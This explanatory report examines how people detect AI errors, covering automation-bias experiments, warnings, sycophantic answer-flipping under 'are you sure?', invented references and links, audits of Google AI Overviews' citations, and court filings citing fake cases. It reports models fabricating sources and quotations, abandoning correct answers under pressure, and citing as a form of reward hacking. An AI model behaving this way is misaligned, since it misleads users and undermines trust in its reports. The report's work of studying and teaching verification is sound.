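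Those averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups got sound advice. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points per altered case. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done alone. Some of the gap may exist because good suggestions helped the first group.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

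Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but little when it was right, as one would expect if knowledge narrows the range of believable answers. Yet specialists who had read mammograms for years got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using an AI aid were similarly more accurate after correct advice (62.5%) than after incorrect advice (40.0%), and their confidence didn't track whether the advice was right. Lay users reading the same kind of answer lack that training and experience.

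### Whether warnings make people read more carefully

A warning takes almost no effort to read, and Google already prints one under every Overview. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with a task that needed no medical knowledge. Participants looked at pictures of invented tissue samples containing dark and light cells, and labeled each sample positive or negative according to which color was more common. They had to show that they could do this before starting. A simulated AI placed its own label above each picture, and it was right on 50 samples and wrong on 10. The 10 errors were all on samples with the same 60-to-40 mix of colors, so anyone who looked closely at the cells could see the mistake.

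In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group learned beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, a second learned, equivalently, that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. On the samples where the AI was wrong, the groups made errors 13%, 20% and 29% of the time, respectively. Only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically reliable, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. By then the third group had begun to follow the AI more, while the first stayed as cautious as before.

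The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Participants who read it made errors on about 17% of the samples that the AI got wrong, against about 30% for those who didn't. But when Vicente and Matute repeated the comparison with 243 people, the figures were 32% and 35%, too close to count as a difference. People in this third experiment who worked without the AI made errors on 4% of the same samples.

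The warning did have some effect in the third experiment after the researchers switched the AI off. People who hadn't read it kept repeating the AI's mistake on 24% of the relevant samples, compared with 15% for those who had. The 15% was no longer reliably different from the 6% among people who had never had the AI's help. Vicente and Matute conclude that warnings can help, though stronger ones may be necessary. Requarth (2026) argues in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* that warnings about biased AI don't help users avoid its effects. For someone reading an answer and deciding whether to accept it, the three experiments support a position between these two, since the warning clearly helped in one, partly helped in another and failed in one.

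In the third experiment, more than 80% of the participants with AI said afterwards that they had noticed errors, and on average they put the error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 17%. Ignorance of the AI's mistakes therefore doesn't explain the failure. A person can know fairly accurately how often an AI is wrong and still follow it on a particular item. A general notice also looks the same above a right answer as above a wrong one. Since it doesn't show readers where to be careful, its value depends on what they can find themselves.

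### Planted errors and real error rates

The AIs in these experiments were wrong much more often than the ones people use. About half of the AI's answers to Shaw and Nave's puzzles were wrong, as were three of the six suggestions given to one group in the physicians' trial and nearly all of the AI's answers about films. Google's AI Overviews were wrong on 9% of test questions in February 2026. Marcoccia and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash their film questions, and these models often answered correctly. Someone who accepts everything a current system says will therefore be wrong far less often than the participants were.

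The objection is strong enough to rule out the most pessimistic reading of the puzzle results. Even in that experiment, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people without it, because the correct answers helped more than the wrong ones hurt. If participants behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong 9% of the time, they would solve about 67%. The chatbot would have to be wrong on nearly two thirds of the puzzles before people were better off without it.

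People may also behave differently in ordinary use than in a laboratory. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, in which researchers compared notes written by physicians with and without the chatbot's help. They found no systematic differences, which suggests that the physicians weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But similar notes don't show what a physician would do with a wrong assessment.

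The low detection rate holds despite this objection. It is the share of wrong answers that people catch, so making wrong answers rarer doesn't by itself raise it. The tissue-sample experiments support this. Their AI was wrong only one time in six, but people still followed about a third of its wrong labels when the evidence was on the screen. Almost nobody made those mistakes when working without the AI. No experiment here tested an AI as reliable as current ones on ordinary factual questions, and Marcoccia and colleagues say that the effect of reliable advice on people's willingness to say "I don't know" remains untested. Rarer errors could even make readers less watchful.

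The kind of error matters more than the differences in these studies' error rates might suggest. People rejected roughly two thirds of the wrong labels when they could see the cells, and about a fifth of the wrong puzzle answers when they had to do a sum. On film details, where they had only memory to rely on, fewer than one answer in ten was right. The tasks and participants differ too much for an exact comparison, but the order fits the explanation that reading works when the page contains what people need to check the answer. As AI improves, the errors that remain may also be the ones readers are least able to find. All three of the newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried still failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in the film *Like a Cat on a Highway*. One question is weak evidence, but most readers have nothing to compare with an answer about such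 an obscure detail.

The puzzle results give a rough idea of how much reading helps when 9% of answers are wrong. Of 1,000 answers, 90 would be wrong, and a reader who catches 20% of these would reject 18. The same reader would also reject 7% of the right answers, or about 66. Nearly four in five rejections would be mistakes, so it is better to look up a doubtful answer than to discard it. At two minutes each, looking up those 84 answers would take just under three hours, compared with 33 hours for all 1,000, but 72 of the 90 wrong answers would go unchecked.

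## Asking the AI for its sources or for a second look

A user who doubts an answer can ask the chatbot "what is your source?", "are you sure?" or "how confident are you?" Asking takes seconds and requires no knowledge of the subject. But the reply comes from the same system as the answer, so it helps only if it adds something new, such as a page the user can open or a calculation they can follow.

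In a November 2026 study, Biswas and Lin measured how often people question a chatbot's answers. They used a language model to label 489,283 exchanges, each made up of an answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of these, the answer contained something checkable and the user responded to it. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of those cases. A minority did much of the questioning, and in the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned 70% or more of the answers. After asking for evidence or confirmation, users accepted the new reply in their next message 44% of the time, asked again 22% of the time and disputed it 17% of the time.

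Users had reason to ask for sources because, as described earlier, 31.9% of answers invoked an authority but only 1.33% showed a web address. Allowing for the software's mistakes in spotting appeals to authority lowers the ratio from 24 to 1 to about 16 to 1. The logs don't record clicks, so a user who opened a link or searched elsewhere without mentioning it counts as having accepted the answer. The logs also end in 2025 and include many conversations that people chose to share publicly, so the percentages may not describe ordinary use today.

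### What the system does when asked for a source

If the chatbot can search the web, it may turn the request into search queries, retrieve some pages and choose which to cite. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) studies these steps in ChatGPT 5.2 to 5.5 and finds that pages retrieved more often across repeated runs are more likely to be cited. Without search, the model writes a reference like any other text, by predicting likely words. The reference will have authors, a title and a year because references usually do, whether or not the work exists.

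Even a page the AI retrieves when asked for a source may have had nothing to do with its original answer. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) distinguishes between citing sources while writing and adding citations to a finished text. Asking for a source afterwards is likely to produce the second kind of citation. The page may well support the claim, but the system may have found it by looking for something that agreed with what it had already written.

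This can also happen when the system is given the pages from the start. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), researchers pasted four words into passages that had no other connection to a claim. On two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, about one in seven sentences with a citation pointed to such a passage. On another dataset the rate was 3%, so the rate depends heavily on the material.

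### Telling a retrieved source from a composed one

Users can first look for a sign that the chatbot searched, such as a search notice or clickable links. If it didn't search and gives only an author, title and year, they should assume it composed the reference.

A link is better evidence, but chatbots can make up links too. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems that could search the web, most of them from 2025. Between 5% and 18% of the links didn't open, depending on the system. The researchers looked up the dead links in the Wayback Machine, a free public archive of old web pages. An archived copy means that the page once existed. If there is no copy, the system probably made up the address, although the archive is incomplete. By this test, 3% to 13% of all links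 had never existed.

The mix of dead links that had once worked and made-up ones varied by system. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research tool, which writes long reports, had archived copies, but none of those from four of OpenAI's ordinary search models did. A long list didn't mean the links were real, since Google's deep research tool gave the most links, at 113 per question, and had the highest share of made-up ones.

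Users can test a reference that has no link by searching for its title. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, found references that combined a real title with the identification number of an unrelated paper, such as the title of a cardiovascular study with the number of an orthodontics paper. Even when the title and number matched, the list of authors was right only 52% of the time. When the list was wrong, the first author was usually correct and the others were invented. A wrong co-author therefore suggests that the model composed the reference from memory, even if the paper is real.

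### How the request affects invented references

Topaz and colleagues gave 26 models biomedical passages with a missing reference and asked them to supply it without searching the web. The models invented 55.4% of the references, and the five released in 2026 invented 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to give a reference in about half of its replies. It invented 21.3% of the references it did give.

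The wording of the request also matters. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked for references in five ways, again without search. The table shows how many of the references they could match to a real publication.

| Request | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Five references | 38.1% | 23.5% |
| Five, with an instruction not to claim access to training documents | 34.9% | 17.5% |
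| Eight, for a survey of different approaches | 47.5% | 20.3% |
| Five, from a set range of recent years | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| Eight, with all of these conditions | 10.6% | 0.5% |

Some of the unmatched references were real, but the software couldn't confirm them. Still, limiting the years caused a steep drop in matches. A user wouldn't have noticed, because nearly all the references had dates in the requested range. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) found a similar pattern in ten models. Asking for "recent and influential" work instead of "seminal and foundational" work raised the share of invented references by 19 percentage points, and the share rose in every model.

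Naser also gave the models the same topics without asking for references, and none of the 3,030 replies contained a formal citation. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a cue to cite raised the rate of fake citations from 35% to 75% in models trained to act as assistants, partly because they cited more. If a chatbot can't search, asking for its source may therefore produce an invented reference where there was none before.

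Newer models don't always give more reliable references. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) found that, without internet access, 2026 models from three Chinese developers gave more references than their predecessors, and more fake ones. The paper suggests that training with search tools taught the models to cite, and that they keep doing so when the tools are missing. But *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) found that GPT-5.5's references are easier to verify when the model reasons for longer. In one physics project described in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), all 44 references from ChatGPT Pro 5.5 were real and correct in every detail.

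### "Are you sure?"

When a user asks "are you sure?", the model receives the conversation so far with those words added and writes a likely continuation. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) points out that the model has no internal confidence meter and, without tools, cannot look up the fact. Training also pushes models toward agreement. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' finding that the people rating chatbot replies tended to favor agreeable answers over correct ones. It also cites a 2023 experiment in which asking "are you sure?" made ten models change 46% of their answers.

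Saadat and Nemzer put 200 mathematics and reasoning questions to four more recent models and followed every answer with "Are you sure?"

| Model | Right at first | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 174 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 79 |

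Suppose a user asks GPT-5.2 one of these questions and will lose $20 by acting on a wrong answer. Its first answer is wrong on 67 of the 200 questions, so the expected loss is $6.70. If the user spends five seconds asking "are you sure?" and adopts the new answer, 133 of the 200 are wrong and the expected loss rises by $6.60, to $13.30.

Whether the question helps depends on how often the model's first answers are wrong. Let *r* be the share of wrong answers that it corrects and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils. A user who always adopts the latest answer gains only if the chance of error, *p*, exceeds *s*/(*r* + *s*). With the rates in the table, that threshold is 5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 47% for Llama 4 Scout and 86% for GPT-5.2. These rates may not carry over to easier questions, but the calculation explains why asking becomes riskier as first answers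 improve, since there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

An unchanged answer isn't very reassuring either, since even Gemini 3 Pro left 24 of its 31 wrong answers wrong. A changed answer is a reason to look the matter up, because the user can't tell which version is right.

A blunter challenge can be worse. When Saadat and Nemzer wrote "You are wrong!" instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5's right answers fell from 131 to 49, while GPT-5.2's fell only to 114. A user would have to know how a particular model responds to each wording to know which to avoid.

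More recent models change their answers less often. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, challenged eleven models in about 760,000 replayed conversations. On moral questions, "Are you sure?" had little effect on most of them. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in 2 of 24,000 replies, and Claude Opus 5's answers hardly changed. But these questions had no agreed right answers, so the result shows only that the models were stable.

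On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation when challenged. Under most of the polite challenges, the share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and most of those ended on the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one when the user stated a contrary opinion. In one case, it had correctly answered that a counter would end below 93.5, and the user claimed to be fairly confident of the opposite. The true value was 87. Haiku replied that it would recalculate carefully but then gave 94 without showing any working, an omission that a user could notice even without being able to do the sum.

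Studies disagree on whether pushing back does more good than harm. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that two small models dropped 42% and 43% of their right answers under pressure, but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. In SycEval, a 2025 test summarized in *PARROT* (2025), changes from wrong to right were more common than the reverse. The content of the challenge may explain some of the disagreement. Gupta and colleagues found that naming an answer made small models 14 to 50 percentage points more likely to give it. This helps a user who already knows the right answer, but a lay user who offers a wrong guess may get it back. Answers are also least stable on some of the subjects where lay users most need help. In *Who Flips?* (2026), models faced with a plausible wrong argument gave up right answers more readily in professional law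 and moral disputes than in mathematics.

### "How confident are you?"

Asking the model to rate its confidence as a number, unlike expressing doubt, doesn't invite it to change its answer. But the number is generated text, like the answer, and may not reflect how likely the answer is to be right.

Saadat and Nemzer asked the same four models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 100. They added the rating to a model's score when the answer was right and subtracted it when the answer was wrong. The average scores were 69.0 for Gemini 3 Pro, 42.7 for GPT-5.2, 39.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and −8.9 for Llama 4 Scout. Saadat and Nemzer interpret a positive score as a sign that a model is generally more confident when it is right.

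That interpretation is too generous, because a model that is usually right gets a positive score even if it gives every answer the same rating. Gemini 3 Pro had 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, so it would also have scored 69.0 by rating every answer 100. Its score is therefore no evidence that a user could use its ratings to decide which answers to doubt. Rating every answer 100 would have given GPT-5.2 only 33 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 31. Both scored higher than that, and since no rating can exceed 100, their right answers must have been rated at least 29 and 24 points higher, on average, than their wrong ones.

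For those two models, the ratings could help a user decide which of several answers to check first, but an answer rated 90 doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of being right. More informative ratings also didn't make a model more likely to keep its answers when questioned, since GPT-5.2 still gave up more than half of its right answers when asked if it was sure.

### Requests that give the user something to check

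In April 2026 the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarize a paper he had co-written about using poetry to discuss environmental change. The summary reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study hadn't measured memory and contained no such figure. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) recommends asking for the title, author, year and link of the source for every factual statement, along with the exact sentence that supports it. Asking only "What is your source?" would have been a weaker request, because Claude could have named a real paper that didn't contain the finding.

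The same approach works for the other two questions. Each request below asks for something that the user can inspect.

| Instead of | Ask | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| "What is your source?" | "Search the web, link to a page that supports this and quote the exact sentence. If you can't find one, tell me." | Whether the sentence is on the page |
| "Are you sure?" | "Work this out again from the beginning and show every step." | Whether there is new working, and whether the steps add up |
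| "How confident are you?" | "List the claims for which you have no source." | Which claims to look up first |

It is better not to suggest an answer when asking for sources, or to limit their publication years unless the date matters. If the chatbot can't search, the user can ask for references again in a new conversation and start with those that appear both times. When Naser repeated requests to the same model, 88.9% of the references that came up at least twice were real.

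A chatbot that can open pages can do some of the checking. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in the models' final answers fell below 1%. But a working link may still lead to a page that doesn't contain the claim.

Illingworth warns that chatbots can invent the quotation as well, so the user still has to open the page. He estimates that checking a figure takes about two minutes. A user who didn't know the poetry paper could open it and search for "27%", and would find nothing.

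## Opening the cited sources

Opening a cited page lets the user compare the answer with text that the chatbot didn't write. This takes minutes instead of seconds, but it can reveal a believable error even to someone who knows nothing about the subject. The check has four steps, and if a citation fails an early one, the user can usually skip the rest. The times below are rough estimates for someone used to browsing the web.

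| Step | What to do | Time | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the source exists | Open the link, or search for the title | Under a minute | Almost none for a web page, some for a court case |
| Find the passage | Search the page for a name or number from the claim | Seconds on a short page, ten minutes or more in a long report | Guessing which words the source uses |
| Compare it with the claim | Match the people, dates, places, amounts and conditions | One or two minutes | Close reading, and sometimes technical vocabulary |
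| Judge the source | Look at who published it, when, and how they would know | A minute or more | Some familiarity with the field |

Many links in Google's AI Overviews jump straight to a particular passage. On other pages, the quickest way to find the relevant passage is the browser's search function (Ctrl+F on most computers, "Find in page" on most phones). A surname or an unusual figure works better than a common word. Trying variants also helps, since a page may have "27 percent" where the answer has "27%". Scanned documents may have no searchable text, so the reader has to use the table of contents or skim.

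The comparison needs the most care because a passage can match a claim's wording but describe something else. One Overview collected by Xu and colleagues gave 10:30 p.m. as the approximate end of the 2026 Oscars. A cited page included the phrase "ending around 10:30 p.m. ET", but it referred to the 2025 ceremony. A reader who searched for "10:30" and stopped at the first match would have missed the difference in year.

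Technical language makes the comparison harder still. In a Pennsylvania lawsuit, an attorney cited the real case *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about what someone suing for defamation must prove. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) report in *Who Checks the Citations?* that the case contains no such rule. To discover that, a reader has to read the court opinion and understand it well enough to be sure the rule isn't there. A lay user can usually match a date or an amount, but is much less able to confirm that a legal ruling or a clinical trial supports the conclusion drawn from it.

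Paywalls are rare on the pages that Overviews cite, but social media is a bigger obstacle. Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites made up 14.2% of the citations in Xu and colleagues' audit, and many of their pages require an account or make the reader search a video for the relevant remark. Pages also change. If an Overview gives a temperature of 61 degrees and the linked forecast now gives 58, the forecast may have been 61 when Google wrote the answer.

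Judging the source comes last because it matters only if the source contains the claim. The sources Google cites are fairly credible on average. Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of websites from 0 to 1, using an index built from expert and public ratings. The pages cited in Overviews averaged 0.732, against 0.645 for the ordinary results on the same screen. But readers can't infer much about a particular page from the average, and those new to a subject may not know which organizations have first-hand knowledge of it.

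### Two audits of Google's citations

Xu and colleagues carried out a version of the second and third steps on 98,020 claims from Overviews that Google displayed in March and April 2026. They used a language model to compare each claim with the text of the pages cited in the same Overview.

| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page states the claim | 84.6% |
| The pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
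| The cited pages conflict with one another | 1.4% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The claim does not appear in the retrieved text | 7.0% |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that the audit counted as unsupported. Claims that involved a conflict a reader could have found by opening the links account for 4.1 percentage points. For example, an Overview dated the film *Good Grief* to 2024, as a Netflix page did, but a cited article in The Hollywood Reporter gave 2023. The other 7.0 points were claims missing from the text of the cited pages. One such claim was that the website AXS sold tickets for the Coachella music festival, but the cited pages named other sellers.

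The 7.0 points probably overstate the problem. The researchers' software didn't read social media pages, and about 60% of the contradicted or missing claims came from Overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported every such claim, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also caused false failures. The audit found support for only 48% of claims in the climate category, mainly because forecasts had changed before the software reached them. But the audit was lenient about vague support, and counted the claim about the Oscars as supported. Two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts and disagreed with two, both of which had been too generous.

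Oumi, the AI company behind the 91% accuracy figure for February 2026, got a much worse result. When Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of answers that were correct but not fully supported by their citations also rose, from 37% to 56%. The support figures come from only the 158 questions for which Oumi could obtain usable Overviews and citations in both rounds. Accuracy on those questions rose from 89% to 94%. The New York Times, which asked Oumi to run the test, reports 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, but Oumi describes them as shares of all answers. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%.

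Of the 1,609 Overviews in Oumi's larger sample from February, 39% were correct and fully supported, 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong. A third of the individual claims lacked support, three times the rate that Xu and colleagues found.

The 11% and 56% figures differ partly because Xu and colleagues counted claims, while Oumi counted whole answers, and a single unsupported claim is enough for an answer to count as unsupported. When Xu and colleagues counted whole Overviews, 58% contained at least one unsupported claim, which is close to Oumi's result. But their Overviews had about 13 claims each, against three in Oumi's sample, so the choice of unit can't explain the difference in the rates per claim.

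The main reason for that difference is probably how much of each page the auditors read. Oumi compared claims only with the passages that Google's links pointed to. Xu and colleagues used the full text of every cited page, so they would have found a date three paragraphs below the highlighted sentence. A user who reads only the highlighted sentence is in the same position as Oumi's software, and should search the rest of the page before deciding that the claim isn't there.

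The questions also differed. Xu and colleagues used searches trending on Google, while Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of factual questions written by OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, a question entered the set only if at least one AI model had failed it in screening. Obscure facts are less likely to have a page that states them clearly.

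Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said Oumi's study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Google prefers a corrected version with about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. That answers the complaint about wrong answers fairly well, and errors in the answer key don't affect whether a linked page supports a claim. The complaint about unrepresentative questions is stronger. For everyday searches, Xu and colleagues' 11% is the better guide, although their trending searches leaned heavily toward sport and entertainment. Oumi also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells tools for building AI models, including ones that detect unsupported claims.

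In Oumi's figures, about 6% of the supported claims came from Overviews that got the main answer wrong, compared with about 12% of the unsupported ones. This suggests that when a reader can't find a supporting passage, the main answer is about twice as likely to be wrong as when the passage is there, though it is still right about seven times in eight. A passage that contradicts the claim is much stronger evidence of an error, because either the answer or its source must be mistaken.

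### Checking three claims out of ten

Few people will open a source for every claim, so it helps to know what checking only some of them can achieve. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, each with an 11% chance of being unsupported, whether or not the others are supported. The chance that all ten are supported is 0.89^10, or about 31%, so the answer has about a 69% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

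A user who checks three of the ten claims at random has a 30% chance of finding at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.89³). At two minutes per claim, this takes six minutes, compared with twenty for all ten. If exactly one of the ten claims is unsupported, the user will miss it 70% of the time, so finding no problems in three claims is only mildly reassuring about the other seven.

Real errors aren't independent. The median Overview in Xu and colleagues' audit had 12 claims. If each claim had failed independently at the average rate, only about a quarter of such Overviews would have been fully supported, but 41.9% of all the Overviews were. The rest had two or three unsupported claims each on average, and 64 had no supported claims.

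Because of this clustering, both the 69% and the 30% are somewhat too high for a typical answer of that length. It also means that someone who finds an unsupported claim is probably reading one of the worse answers and has good reason to check more of it. If three of the ten claims lack support, checking three at random gives a 71% chance of finding at least one of them.

Checking randomly selected sources suits a user who wants to know whether an answer is generally reliable. But a traveler who needs to know when a visa expires should check that date, because confirming the embassy's address would reveal little about it.

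### How often people open the links

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzes the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. Users clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% without one.

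Pew's method could have missed some clicks. The researchers counted only the next page a person visited and matched it against the first three links in the summary. They also collected the summaries by rerunning the searches in April, by which time some of the links may have changed. Even so, clicking is unlikely to be common, given that Pew found a rate of only 1%. Skipping the links is also sometimes reasonable, since many searches are for things like match times, which aren't worth two minutes of checking.

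People open few links even when asked to evaluate an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates asked nine chatbots questions and judged the accuracy of the answers. The researchers recorded when students clicked a reference or hovered over it, which often brings up a preview. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. For most of the chatbots, students still rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5.

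Twelve students are too few to say much about differences between chatbots. Unless the interface shows the relevant excerpt, hovering may reveal only a title and a website name, which helps with the first step but not with the comparison.

Surveys give much higher figures, but these depend on who is counted. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of people across 27 countries and territories always or often click through from AI chatbots to the original news sources. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reports 42% from the same research. The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, so it indicates how much traffic news publishers might expect. The 42% is a share of the 9% who get news from chatbots, which works out to just under 4% of the whole sample.

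The 42% is still far from Pew's 1%. Pew observed each visit, while survey respondents described their own habits. The Reuters Institute warns that respondents may misremember or give the answer that sounds responsible. Someone who opens one link a day might honestly choose "often" while ignoring dozens of others. People who use a chatbot for news have also chosen to do so and tend to follow the news closely, while Google shows its summary to everyone.

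Among people who clicked through, chatbot users were more likely than search or social media users to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source. They were less likely to say they wanted more detail (51%, against 59% for search and 60% for social media).

### Court filings with invented cases

Court records show what can happen when nobody takes even the first step. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that the share of US federal civil cases brought by people without a lawyer rose from 11.33% to 16.94% after generative AI became widely available. Complaints whose style suggested AI drafting contained more citations than others and came disproportionately from first-time filers.

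Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Around the end of 2025 it held about 712 decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. By October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people without lawyers and 587 involved lawyers. The database can't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many filings contained invented cases that went unnoticed.

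The entries give some idea of what each step would have caught. Of 29 entries from the first half of November 2025 that involved people without lawyers, 22 list at least one invented case or law. Thirteen of those list no other fault, so checking that each source existed would have caught everything listed. The other nine also list false quotations or misdescriptions of real cases. The remaining seven of the 29 list only false quotations or misdescriptions, which the filers could have found only by reading the sources.

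The existence check itself is simple. An American case citation gives the volume, series and first page of the printed reports that contain the decision. Anyone can enter it at CourtListener, a free archive run by a nonprofit organization, and see whether a case comes up with the right name. The name matters because AI systems attach invented or mistaken names to real page references. In a test by Liu and colleagues, a ChatGPT model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". There is a case at that reference, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

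Looking up ten citations this way might take 10 to 20 minutes. In *Grimmer v. Citibank*, the bank's lawyers pointed out that the plaintiff had cited cases that didn't exist. He admitted using an AI drafting tool and apologized. The court declined to sanction him but dismissed his complaint. In *McNae v. ARAG Insurance*, the court struck out the filing and imposed a $100 penalty. Even without a penalty, a filer who cites an invented case loses the support it was meant to give the argument.

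A warning doesn't always lead to a better check. When a credit union told a Wisconsin court that the cases in a woman's brief didn't exist, she replied with eight new ones. The court could not locate four of them from her citations, according to Charlotin. In *Smith v. Santander Consumer USA*, the plaintiff got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained more AI errors.

Lack of access explains some of these failures. Westlaw and Lexis, the most complete American collections, require subscriptions, and CourtListener is missing some real cases. But wrongly suspecting a real case usually does little harm to someone preparing a filing, because they can instead cite one they can read.

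CanLII, a free database, covers every jurisdiction in Canada, yet National Magazine counts at least 249 fictitious citations in 138 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and April 2026. In a similar count by Law360 Canada, 87 of 111 decisions involved people representing themselves. Free access evidently isn't enough if people don't know they need to look. Liu and colleagues cite American courts that have found that litigants without lawyers are often unaware that AI can invent a case.

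### Automatic citation checkers

Software can now do part of this work. Some checkers look up a reference's title, authors and publication details in databases, and others ask a language model whether the reference seems real. More elaborate systems, called agents, can search repeatedly and read the results before giving a verdict.

*HALLMARK* measures how well language models detect faulty academic references from memory alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 16.1% of the good ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged only 5.0% of the good ones but caught fewer than half of the faulty ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91.1% of the faulty ones but wrongly flagged 70.2% of the good ones, so its warnings barely help readers tell faulty references from good ones.

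The share of flagged references that are actually faulty depends on where the references came from. If 2 of every 100 references are faulty, which the researchers consider realistic for papers submitted to a conference, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would flag about two faulty references and about 16 good ones. When chatbots write references from memory, many more are faulty. In tests, recent models invented about a third of them. If 35 of 100 are faulty and the same rates apply, Claude would flag 32 faulty references and about 10 good ones. A lay user with such a list could reasonably start by looking up the flagged references, but three of the unflagged ones would also be faulty.

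Even with up to five database lookups per reference, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 47.8% of the good references, though it caught 96.7% of the faulty ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, even though each database covers only part of the literature. People checking by hand can make the same mistake, and trying a second database before calling a reference invented can help them avoid it. Recent publications need particular care because, without lookups, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of good references to papers from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41% for older papers.

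A two-stage system did much better. It ran a rule-based program first and sent only the uncertain references to a language model. One version caught 99.0% of faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of good ones. But the researchers developed the rule-based program alongside the test, and they treat this result as an upper bound.

All of these tools check whether a reference is real and its details are correct, but not whether the source supports the claim. A user who runs one still has to check that.

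Liu and colleagues tested checkers on 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed before 2022, half of which they had planted errors in, and on 300 AI-written descriptions of court rulings. An agent using GPT-5, which could search legal databases and the web, found 84.4% of the errors, including 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misdescribed rulings. But it scored only 55.0% on a measure that also penalizes false alarms, which implies that roughly six in ten of its flags were wrong. It took an average of 15.3 steps, such as running a search or opening a document, to check each excerpt.

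Some of the unexpected flags were useful. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, the same researchers' summary of an earlier round of results, reports that the agent found more than ten mistakes that the people who wrote the original briefs had missed. One brief had cited volume 216 of a series instead of volume 276.

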